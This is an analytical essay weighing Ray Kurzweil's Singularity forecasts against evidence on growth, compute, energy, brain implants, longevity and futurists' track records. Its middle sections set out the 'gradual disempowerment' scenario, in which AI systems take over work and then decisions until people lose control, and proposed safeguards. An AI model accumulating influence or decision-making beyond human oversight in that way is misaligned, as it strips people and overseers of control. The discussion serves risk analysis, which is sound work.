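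He suspected that extra computing adds little value on some problems. Weather forecasts, for instance, improve slowly and steadily while the computing behind them grows exponentially. He was not convinced that the Singularity was near, but he did not rule out very fast growth, and he thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* and again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*. The October subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something that is always twenty years away. In the new introduction, he says that AI may transform coding and mathematics but not most other fields, in which case investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He thinks this outcome is more plausible at present, but adds that "no one can tell for sure".

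His comparison of AI with fusion is unfair, because AI had already produced major mathematical proofs when he made it. His economic point is stronger. The reply is that if a computer can do a person's job, money now spent on wages, which make up more than half of all income, could go to computers on top of existing computing budgets. Demand for computation could then be far more elastic than in the past. Spending on AI chips rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025 while the price of computation fell, which suggests an elasticity well above 1. But investors paid for many of those chips in the hope of future customers, so the increase partly reflects expected demand.

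### How fast can firms change?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread about as slowly as earlier inventions. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Factories took around forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came after they rebuilt their factories with a small motor at each machine and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet the same delays, especially in places such as hospitals, where mistakes are dangerous.

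Their critics answer that electric motors could not help anyone redesign a factory, whereas human-level AI could write the new procedures, train the staff and run a new competing firm. Old firms would then have to adapt or lose their customers. AI has already spread much faster than electricity did, reaching more than a billion people about four years after the launch of ChatGPT, but asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller change than reorganising a company. Building a factory would also require planning permission, even with the self-improving machine that I. J. Good described.

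Governments can slow adoption too. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold back explosive growth for decades, since the gains would be enormous and any country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. They cite England's bans on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. But England was trying to keep its technology from other countries that were eager to adopt it. A better comparison might be nuclear power or genetically modified crops, which many countries restricted at home for decades despite the economic cost.

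On present evidence, slow adoption is the best reason to doubt double-digit growth before the mid-2030s. It is a weaker reason to doubt such growth by 2066, since adoption in the factories took roughly forty years.

### A bet that ends in 2033

On 15 August 2026 Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed to bet on the question, and three other people joined them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms.

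| | Fast growth | No fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bettors | William MacAskill ($10,000), Samuel Albanie ($25,000), Tom Cohen ($25,000) | Ben Moll ($40,000), Andrew Ho ($200,000) |
| Wins if | US output per person rises at least 15% within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033 | It never does |

The official figures for real output per person decide the bet. The rise is measured from the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so no one can win just because the economy rebounds from a recession. The bettors also agreed to count only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

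The odds are four to one, so the bet favors MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20% and Moll's side if it is below. MacAskill may well think he will probably lose. American output per person grew that fast in the early 1940s, when war production put idle people and factories to work, but the economy has no comparable slack now.

The threshold is half the growth rate usually used to define explosive growth, and the deadline is twelve years before Kurzweil's Singularity. The sceptics will have been badly wrong if MacAskill's side wins. If it loses, forecasts of explosive growth in the early 2030s will have failed, but the economy could still grow by 15% in 2040.

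### Chips, power and borrowed money

Machine workers need chips. If software as efficient as the brain existed, the AI chips sold in 2025 could run about 12 million human-equivalent workers, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates of the brain's computing power and of how fully owners use their chips. Since machines don't sleep, they could fill about 50 million full-time jobs. The world's workforce is well over 3 billion, so chip sales would have to grow many times over before machines could do most of its work, and a new chip factory takes several years to build.

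The machine workers would also need electricity. An Nvidia H100, the chip in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, draws about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. A billion machine workers would therefore use around 7,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than a fifth of the world's present supply. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, they would use more than twice the whole supply. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. These limits are not permanent, because newer chips do more with each unit of power and countries can build more power stations. But grid connections and power stations take years to build, and robots, mines and factories would add to the demand.

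Money may run short sooner, because models of explosive growth assume that people keep reinvesting the gains from AI, and so far investors have mostly paid before seeing those gains. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) puts the technology companies' investment at $1 trillion and says productivity may have to nearly triple to justify it.

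Investors became nervous in the autumn of 2026, and shares tied to AI fell. Lower share prices make it harder for companies to raise money by selling new shares, so they must rely more on profits or loans. Large cloud companies have already issued bonds to pay for data centres, and the Bank of England has warned that borrowing to invest in AI could increase the risks to financial stability. Chip makers have also invested in AI companies that buy their chips, so trouble at one company could spread to others.

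Some of the largest chip buyers earn large profits from other businesses and could keep building data centres through a bad year. Companies that borrow to build them, and AI laboratories that spend more than they earn, depend much more on investors continuing to fund them. If lenders withdrew, chip orders would fall quickly, and slower growth in computing power would slow both AI research and the supply of machine workers.

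AI's existing capabilities would survive a crash. British investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, and American investors lost fortunes on fibre-optic cable around 2000, but the tracks and cables stayed in use. Less would be left this time because AI chips lose their value within a few years, but the trained models and research methods would remain. A slump that delayed construction by five years would probably win Moll the bet. It would also make Kurzweil's 2045 date more doubtful, but would still leave 35 of the 40 years to 2066.

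## Would people merge with machines or lose control to them?

People could still make the decisions in an economy where machines do most of the work, so the last step of the transition is a change in who decides. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines by connecting their brains to computers, overcoming ageing and eventually copying their minds. In his view, the dominant intelligence would therefore still be human. But machines could also become dominant without any change to human bodies or brains, by taking over first the work and then the decisions.

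### Robots in the blood

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that robots the size of blood cells, which he calls nanobots, would be viable by about 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with nearby neurons. They could replace sensory input with a virtual world, or add new connections to the brain. People would inject or swallow them, without surgery. In his 2024 book, he expects nanobots to link brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

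Medicine already uses tiny particles to carry drugs. Researchers have also built devices from folded DNA that open inside a tumour and cut off its blood supply, though only in animals. Neither is a robot that can compute and communicate inside a brain. In late 2025, teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described something closer, a swimming robot with its own sensors and computer. At about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, it is smaller than a grain of salt but has the volume of some 30,000 red blood cells. It also runs on light, which doesn't reach far into the body.

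In his essay, Kurzweil gives the rate of miniaturisation as a 5.6-fold reduction in length each decade. At that rate, a robot 200 micrometres wide would shrink to the width of a blood cell in about 19 years, around 2044. It would then have to pass safety tests in people.

### What brain implants can do

Brain implants are much further along. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man who was the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking about it. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists current studies in which people use implants to control computers and robotic arms or to turn intended speech into words. A trial of an implant to restore some vision has not yet started.

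Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by November 2026. American regulators had just allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that could support an application to sell the device. Other companies and universities have implanted similar brain-computer interfaces, but probably no more than hundreds of people worldwide have received one. Far more people have simpler implants, such as the cochlear implants that over a million people use to hear.

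Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys control of the muscles, could communicate through an implant at about 32 words a minute with 97% accuracy. That is a large improvement for someone who can barely speak, but healthy people already talk at about 150 words a minute, so the implant wouldn't help them communicate faster. A merger would need implants that make healthy people think better, and no existing implant does that.

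### Copying a brain

Kurzweil also expects people to copy their minds into computers, which he calls uploading. In 2001 he predicted complete maps of the human brain's neurons and connections by the third decade of this century, which ends in 2030. In his 2005 book, he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading.

The first complete wiring map, published in 1986, was of a worm with 302 neurons. The largest complete maps published by 2025 were of fruit flies, whose brains have about 140,000 neurons. By then, researchers had also mapped about half a billion connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. If the number of neurons in the largest complete map kept growing at the average rate from worm to fly, a human map would arrive around 2107.

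That estimate rests on two points, and Kurzweil would object that it ignores falling costs. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly early. Brain mapping could speed up in the same way, especially as AI takes over the slow work of tracing neurons.

But emulating a brain takes more than a map of which neurons connect. The map doesn't fully show how strong each connection is, how the brain's chemistry changes it, or how it changes with learning. Scientists have had the worm's map for forty years and still can't use it to reproduce everything the worm does. A 2024 simulation of the fly's brain did correctly predict which neurons trigger feeding, so scientists can learn a good deal from wiring alone. Uploading a person would also require the details that make up that person's memories.

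Kurzweil saw another difficulty, which is that an uploaded copy might not be the same person. If someone scanned his brain while he slept and started a copy, the copy would believe it was Ray Kurzweil, but the original would still be in bed and would not agree to die just because a copy existed. Replacing his neurons one at a time seems harmless, but it would also end with a machine version and no biological one. He left the puzzle open. Uploading might therefore create many machines that remember being human without any living person having become a machine.

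### The forecast that was always a few years away

Ageing is the clearest test of Kurzweil's medical forecasts because he has made the same prediction about it for 25 years. He expects longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Reaching that point doesn't require a complete cure. A treatment that gave a 60-year-old another twenty years would be enough if researchers used those years to find a better one. In an early statement of the idea, *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) argued that modest successes in extending life could lead to much larger ones.

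In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that "within ten years" it would be adding more than a year. Computerworld's *Human race on the verge of a massive upgrade* reports that, at some point after his 2005 book, he told a conference that reaching that rate would take a decade and a half. The later dates come from a 2016 interview, the 2024 book and press reports.

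| Forecast made | Date for escape velocity |
|---|---|
| 2001 | By 2011 |
| 2016 | 2029 |
| 2024 | Around 2030, for "the most diligent and informed people" |
| June to October 2026, as reported | 2032 |
| November 2026, as reported | 2029 |

*Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) and *Прогноз* (Зеркало.az, 2026) both give 2032. The November report is *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (24 Канал).

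The 2001 forecast failed badly. American life expectancy at birth rose from 77.0 years in 2001 to 78.7 in 2011, a gain of about two months a year, when the forecast was for more than twelve. It had still not come true by 2021, so it would have failed even with ten more years or with progress assumed to be half as fast. The 2024 version is harder to check, because nobody publishes life expectancy for diligent and informed people.

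Kurzweil's own figures suggest that progress in extending life has slowed. According to 24 Канал, he now says that research gives people back about four months for each year they live, down from his 2001 figure of almost six. World life expectancy did rise by about four months a year between 2000 and 2019, but much of that gain came from preventing child deaths and treating HIV in poorer countries. In the United States, life expectancy rose by only about one month a year between 2000 and 2024, both for newborns and for people aged 65.

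Escape velocity is still far away. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, or rises about 9% a year. To cancel that increase, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by about 8% a year, indefinitely. The American death rate, adjusted for the age of the population, fell by about 1% a year between 2000 and 2019.

The same arithmetic explains why treating one disease after another brings smaller and smaller gains. If medicine halved the risk of death at every age, people would live only about eight years longer, because their risk would double again in that time. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil cites nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas's estimate that eliminating half of medically preventable conditions would extend life expectancy by 150 years. That could only happen if the treatments also stopped the risk of death from rising with age.

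### Could AI change the rate?

In the 2024 paper "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century", the gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined the longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019 and found that improvements in life expectancy had slowed. They estimated that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) reports that average life expectancy had risen but the maximum lifespan had not.

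Their conclusion would not hold if medicine learned to slow ageing itself. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replies that past gains came from treating the diseases of old age one by one, so they may be a poor guide to treatments aimed at the causes of ageing. Animal experiments give this some support. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. But drugs have much smaller effects in mice, and nobody has shown that any of them slows ageing in people.

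Kurzweil thinks AI will speed up drug testing. Hopewell reports that he expects biological simulators to produce safety and effectiveness data "in hours rather than the years" that trials take. AI can help researchers choose which drugs to test, but they would need to check a simulator of human ageing against people who had taken the drugs and grown older, and AI can't make those people age faster. A proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, for example, would follow about 3,000 older people for six years. A trial of that length starting today would end in December 2032.

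Escape velocity by 2032 is therefore very unlikely. It is more plausible by 2066, which leaves time for several generations of treatments. De Grey gives it about even odds by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. But curing ageing would not help people compete with machines, because it would not make a healthy brain think any faster than it does today.

### Losing control without a merger

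People could lose control even without a rebellion by machines or a sudden leap in what they can do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human wishes fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because these systems need human work and thought.
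3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies use their money to shape laws.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens.

The indirect influence in the second step matters most. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, so companies have customers largely because people earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and police officers, and the soldiers and police could refuse an order. If machines produced the output, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, a government would lose much of its reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content.

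People could lose control to machines without anyone intending it. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

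Countries that depend on oil income are the main real-world comparison, since their governments rely less on taxing citizens and often answer to them less. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large source of income that needs few workers. But Norway still depends on its people for nearly everything else, so it isn't a test of full automation.

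### Ownership, law and human choice

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay prosperous by owning the machines and living on the profits, or by receiving payments from the government. But they argue that the owners might still lose control of the decisions, and that citizens who lived on government payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The richest tenth of American households also hold around 90% of the shares that households own, so most people would start with little.

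Ownership is therefore a better defence against poverty than against loss of control. Shareholders can dismiss a manager, but that right does little good if they can't tell when the manager is wrong. If only a few owners could tell, that small group would dominate, and machines would not yet have replaced them.

Law may be a stronger defence, since it can forbid a machine to own property, command troops or decide a court case. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laws depend on the people who write, interpret and enforce them. If AI did those jobs, the law might become too complicated for people to follow, and there would be no human officer to refuse an unlawful order. A parliament could require police machines to refuse such orders, perhaps more reliably than people do, but the protection would then depend on who controlled the machines' training.

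The strongest objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Major conflict could even begin before the most advanced AI arrives, as people react to what they expect.

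This makes a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely. The calls in 2026 to slow AI development are an early example of such a reaction. But resistance works best while machines still need people. A general strike is powerful because the economy stops without the strikers, and it would achieve little once machines could do their jobs. People who wait for clear proof that they are losing control may already have lost their best means of regaining it.

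### One body at a time

The merger would take much longer than a loss of control, even if both technologies worked.

| | Merger | Loss of control without a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Each patient, and medical regulators | Managers and officials |
| How it spreads | Treatment of one person at a time | Copies of software on chips |
| Testing | Years of clinical trials | Weeks or months for much office work, longer where mistakes are dangerous |
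| People who refuse | They stay as they are | They may lose influence anyway |

If the number of people with Neuralink's implant doubled every year from 30, it would pass a billion after 25 doublings, around 2051. Injected nanobots would remove the need for surgery, but they would still require trials and consent. Many people would refuse, and a 20-year-old who refuses today could still be alive in the 2080s. A full merger might therefore have to wait until new generations grow up with the technology.

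A company can give an AI system control of its purchasing in an afternoon. The limits on handing control to AI are mainly those on automation generally, such as the supply of chips and how slowly organisations change, and AI must also become good enough to trust with the decisions. These limits could still delay the handover for decades, but none depends on human biology.

If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, machines would probably have been running companies and government offices for years before many people could merge with them. Even then, merging might not restore human control. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that biological thinking is practically fixed while machine thinking keeps growing, so the biological part of a merged mind would soon contribute very little. He also wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control". He expected superhuman minds to serve unenhanced people,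 but his curves for computing power are not evidence that they would.

### What would keep people in charge

Biological humans could lose their dominance even if none of Kurzweil's medical forecasts come true, but only if AI becomes able to do most of the work and make most of the decisions. If it does, people will have to keep the power to overrule it, and act while they still have bargaining power, to stay in control. Making each AI system follow its instructions would help but would not be enough, because a company could use perfectly obedient machines to weaken everyone else's influence.

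Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan. They recommend measuring the problem, limiting how much influence AI accumulates, strengthening human control and keeping whole institutions in line with human interests. Useful metrics would include the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) emphasises managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

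Governments could also require human approval for the use of force and for changes to the law, and spread ownership of the machines widely before wages collapse. Institutions would need staff who understood the decisions well enough to do more than sign whatever a machine recommends, and enough trained people to run essential services if they had to switch the machines off. These measures would cost money and slow decisions down, so they would probably last only if competing countries accepted similar limits.

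## How much should Kurzweil's record count?

Kurzweil's record should change someone's mind about the Singularity only if it differs from what other forecasters would have achieved. A 42% success rate on his predictions for 2009 would be impressive if most technology forecasters got 10% right, and ordinary if they got 40%. Nobody has graded another person's forecasts from 1999 by the same rules, so the comparison has to use forecasts from other decades, graded by other people.

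### Three science-fiction writers and a think tank

The economist Tyler Cowen has warned against judging futurists by those who became famous for getting some big things right. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing people who were famous for something other than their predictions. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb ignored their fiction and searched about a third of their non-fiction for statements about future technology. It marked each statement as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss".

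The table covers forecasts with a horizon of at least thirty years. Many had no explicit date, so Arb filled one in. A forecast counted as "difficult" if it went beyond the trend of its time or if there was no trend to extrapolate.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring ambiguous | Right, out of all | Difficult ones right, ignoring ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
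| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very safe, such as that there would be no time travel.

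Karnofsky called the overall record "fine" but admitted he had no clear benchmark for that. He also had a stake in the answer, because he was defending the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb's own report, was slightly less positive and found that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

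Luu, who gave Kurzweil 7%, thought both the scoring and Karnofsky's reading of it were too generous. Arb had marked as right a statement that people "may well" use computers' ability to foster creativity to the fullest, though no outcome could have proved it false. It had also marked as right a string of questions about computers in professional sport. Luu also objected that Karnofsky had left out the near misses, which Luu would count as misses. But he accepted that the three writers would do significantly better than the futurists he had graded, even after corrections.

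A small trial shows how much such scores depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score forecasts from one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model generally scored more harshly than Arb, so Spicer adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's. Even then, the two agreed on only 7 of the 10 forecasts both had scored.

Professional futurists did about as well as Asimov and Clarke. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The researcher Richard Albright later asked eight experts to judge the list, and they rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). The best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread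 use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five, which means a probability of 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the first list a probability above 83%. Karnofsky concludes from this case that forecasters can be badly overconfident and still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

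Kurzweil looks roughly average by these standards. Lenient graders gave the older forecasters between about 30% and 50%, and gave Kurzweil 42% for his predictions about 2009 and 24% for those about 2019. He was looking only ten or twenty years ahead, which should have been easier, but many of his forecasts were more specific. Luu, who graded more strictly, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The choice of grader therefore affects the scores far more than the differences between these futurists do.

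### How far ahead can anyone see?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run the largest studies of expert forecasting, wrote that nobody has shown they can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". People often cite his finding that experts' accuracy declined toward chance at about five years. When Muehlhauser reexamined Tetlock's results in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Most of the questions Tetlock classed as long-term looked only three to five years ahead, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts ten years ahead, let alone forty.

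How far ahead people can forecast depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in forecasts of up to 25 years, specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. The accuracy of technology forecasts has also varied by field. Albright's panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Computing was following a steady trend, as Kurzweil has always argued.

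Muehlhauser also looked for a good general measure of long-range accuracy and concluded that it was hard to learn much from past forecasts. Most lack probabilities, and many are too vague to grade. One forecast from 1964, that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Base rates of 30–50% are therefore a rough guide to the scores futurists get from lenient graders, and can't give the probability of any particular event.

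### What better forecasters did differently

Luu also looked for people who had done better. The programmer Steve Yegge made predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu scored them at 4.5 out of 9. In internal memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives correctly predicted that the web browser would become a platform as important as an operating system, but the memos were too vague about dates to score. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets.

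Yegge and the Microsoft executives knew their subject in depth and criticised their own mistakes. When readers discussed Luu's review, Yegge thought they were scoring him too generously. Caplan instead waited for someone to make an extreme claim and then bet against it. This method works well, but it could never have produced an early forecast of a major change. Luu picked these people from memory because he already thought they had been right, so their records can't show how often expertise succeeds. Steve Ballmer also had Microsoft's information, yet he said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

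These examples still suggest that Kurzweil deserves more trust in his own field. He built a career on machines that recognise text and speech, and his forecasts about speech and translation were among his better ones. Armstrong and colleagues accept him as an expert on AI but not on evolution or cosmology. They think his law of accelerating returns is almost certainly wrong as a law of all history, because small accidents could have shifted its milestones by centuries or even millions of years. They find the law much more robust when applied only to computing.

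### A sceptic's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has a longer public record than most of Kurzweil's critics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his forecasts had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was about 8%.

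Many of Brooks's forecasts take this "no earlier than" form, which can fail only if something happens early, so he is right even if it never happens. Such forecasts are much safer than Kurzweil's, especially in a field where many promises have not been kept. Brooks lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars by company executives and others. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count, none had come true.

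Brooks can be generous to himself too, and a strict grader might mark one of his predictions wrong. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to start and finish. He accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service by the start of 2025, but he discounts it because remote staff sometimes help the cars and the choice of stops is still limited.

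Brooks's forecast about AI was half right. He expected the field's "next big thing" to arrive no earlier than 2023 and to be based on already published work. Large language models fit that description, but he did not foresee their role in 2018, and he says he was lucky with the date. Brooks was better at judging how slowly robots and vehicles spread, while Kurzweil was better at foreseeing machines that hold conversations. Their records conflict less than their reputations suggest, and Brooks's successes with robots are weak evidence against fast progress in software.

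### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Past forecasts of AI are the closest comparison for Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029, and they have done badly. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered at about the same number of years away.

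A date about twenty years away is convenient because it is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove it wrong for most of a career. The counts are approximate, because Armstrong had to turn ranges and phrases such as "within thirty years" into single dates. But expert forecasts were similar to both non-expert forecasts and failed ones, which suggests that expertise added little.

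In 1999 Kurzweil put human-level AI thirty years away, and in 2005 he put the Singularity forty years away. He has kept both dates, or nearly so, while the dates in many other AI forecasts have stayed about twenty years away. This makes his forecasts easier to test, though it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor record partly to a lack of feedback, since experts had no human-level AI against which to check their guesses. They also distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress that comes from steady work and money. Managers can often predict grind, such as making chips cheaper, fairly well. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, because nobody could sensibly say when it would be solved. Kurzweil's curves cover grind, so anyone who accepts 2029 because of them must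 also believe that the remaining insights will arrive by then.

### Do people predict rescue just before they die?

Another explanation for AI forecasts is the Maes–Garreau law, which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly proposed in 2007 and named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a great change will arrive just in time to save them from death. Critics often apply it to Kurzweil, who hopes to live long enough for medicine to stop him ageing.

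Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance, so the data don't support the law as a general rule.

It could still be true of Kurzweil himself. He was born in 1948, and an American man of 51 in 1999 could expect to live until about 2026. His date of 2029 is close enough to that to count as a match. He would be 97 in 2045, so that date doesn't match, although he expects medicine to keep him alive until then.

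Even a clear motive would not make the forecast false. The price of chips doesn't depend on what Kurzweil hopes for, and anyone can check his figures. A motive matters more where the forecast rests on his judgement, as when he predicts how soon medicine will outpace ageing.

### Turning the record into odds

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, multiply the old odds by the ratio:

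new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts by giving a Singularity-scale transition a 20% chance by 2045, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If Kurzweil's record has a ratio of 1.5, the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability to 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%. If the ratio is 0.8, the odds fall to 0.2 and the probability to about 17%. The 20% is only an illustration, so the table also shows two other starting points.

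| Starting probability | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 7% | 34% |
| 20% | 17% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 44% | 60% | 91% |

Ratios of 0.8 and 1.5 change the answer much less than a different starting probability does. Two people who start at 5% and 50% will still disagree strongly even if they agree on how much Kurzweil's record should count.

A success rate such as 42% doesn't determine the ratio, because the ratio also depends on false alarms. Suppose Kurzweil would have forecast a dramatic change in 90% of cases where it was coming, and in 60% of cases where it wasn't. The ratio would then be 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. If he forecast every dramatic change whether or not it was coming, the ratio would be 1, and his forecasts would carry no information however many came true. For a ratio of 10, with the same 90%, he would have to raise a false alarm in only 9% of cases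 where no change was coming. His forecasts about virtual touch, nanotubes and ageing make a rate that low very hard to believe.

Kurzweil saw early that cheap computation would matter more to AI than clever rules, and several of his software forecasts came true late. This makes rapid machine progress somewhat more probable. But computing power per dollar has fallen far behind the curve he predicted, and his forecasts for 2019 did worse than those for 2009, which makes a Singularity as early as 2045 somewhat less probable. If the first point has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and the second 0.8, their combined ratio is 1.04, which raises a starting probability of 20% to just under 21%.

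Those two numbers are judgements. A reader who cares most about the direction of Kurzweil's forecasts could defend a ratio of 1.5, and one who cares most about their dates could defend 0.8. It would be hard to defend a ratio of 5, which would raise 20% to 56%, or of 0.2, which would lower it to 5%.

### Why a hundred forecasts are not a hundred tests

Many of Kurzweil's forecasts depend on the same few assumptions, including that computing power will keep getting cheaper at an increasing rate and that people will quickly adopt whatever it makes possible. Armstrong and colleagues describe his method as mainly grouping several exponential trends in computing and extending them. Many of the forecasts therefore succeed or fail together, depending on whether a shared assumption holds.

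A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If 100 forecasts have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, they carry about as much information as nine independent forecasts. Suppose 42 of the 100 succeed. If all 100 were independent, the forecaster's underlying success rate would probably lie between 32% and 52%. With the information of nine forecasts, the range widens to roughly 10–74%. Nobody has measured the correlation for Kurzweil's forecasts, so 0.1 is just an example. The same correction applies to his failures as to his successes.

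Selection is another reason for caution. Imagine 1,000 forecasters with no special insight who each make ten bold forecasts, each with a 10% chance of success. About 13 will get four or more right by luck. Those 13 will write the popular books, and their readers won't hear of most of the others.

Kurzweil's chess forecast is the kind of success this process would pick out. Karnofsky thinks selection is a minor problem for Armstrong's studies, because Kurzweil became known for being interesting at the time, not for being right in hindsight. That is only partly true, since his admirers often cite his early successes. But Kurzweil was already well known when he published his forecasts for 2009 and 2019, and Armstrong graded whole sets of them, not just the famous ones. Armstrong's scores are therefore much better evidence than the chess forecast.

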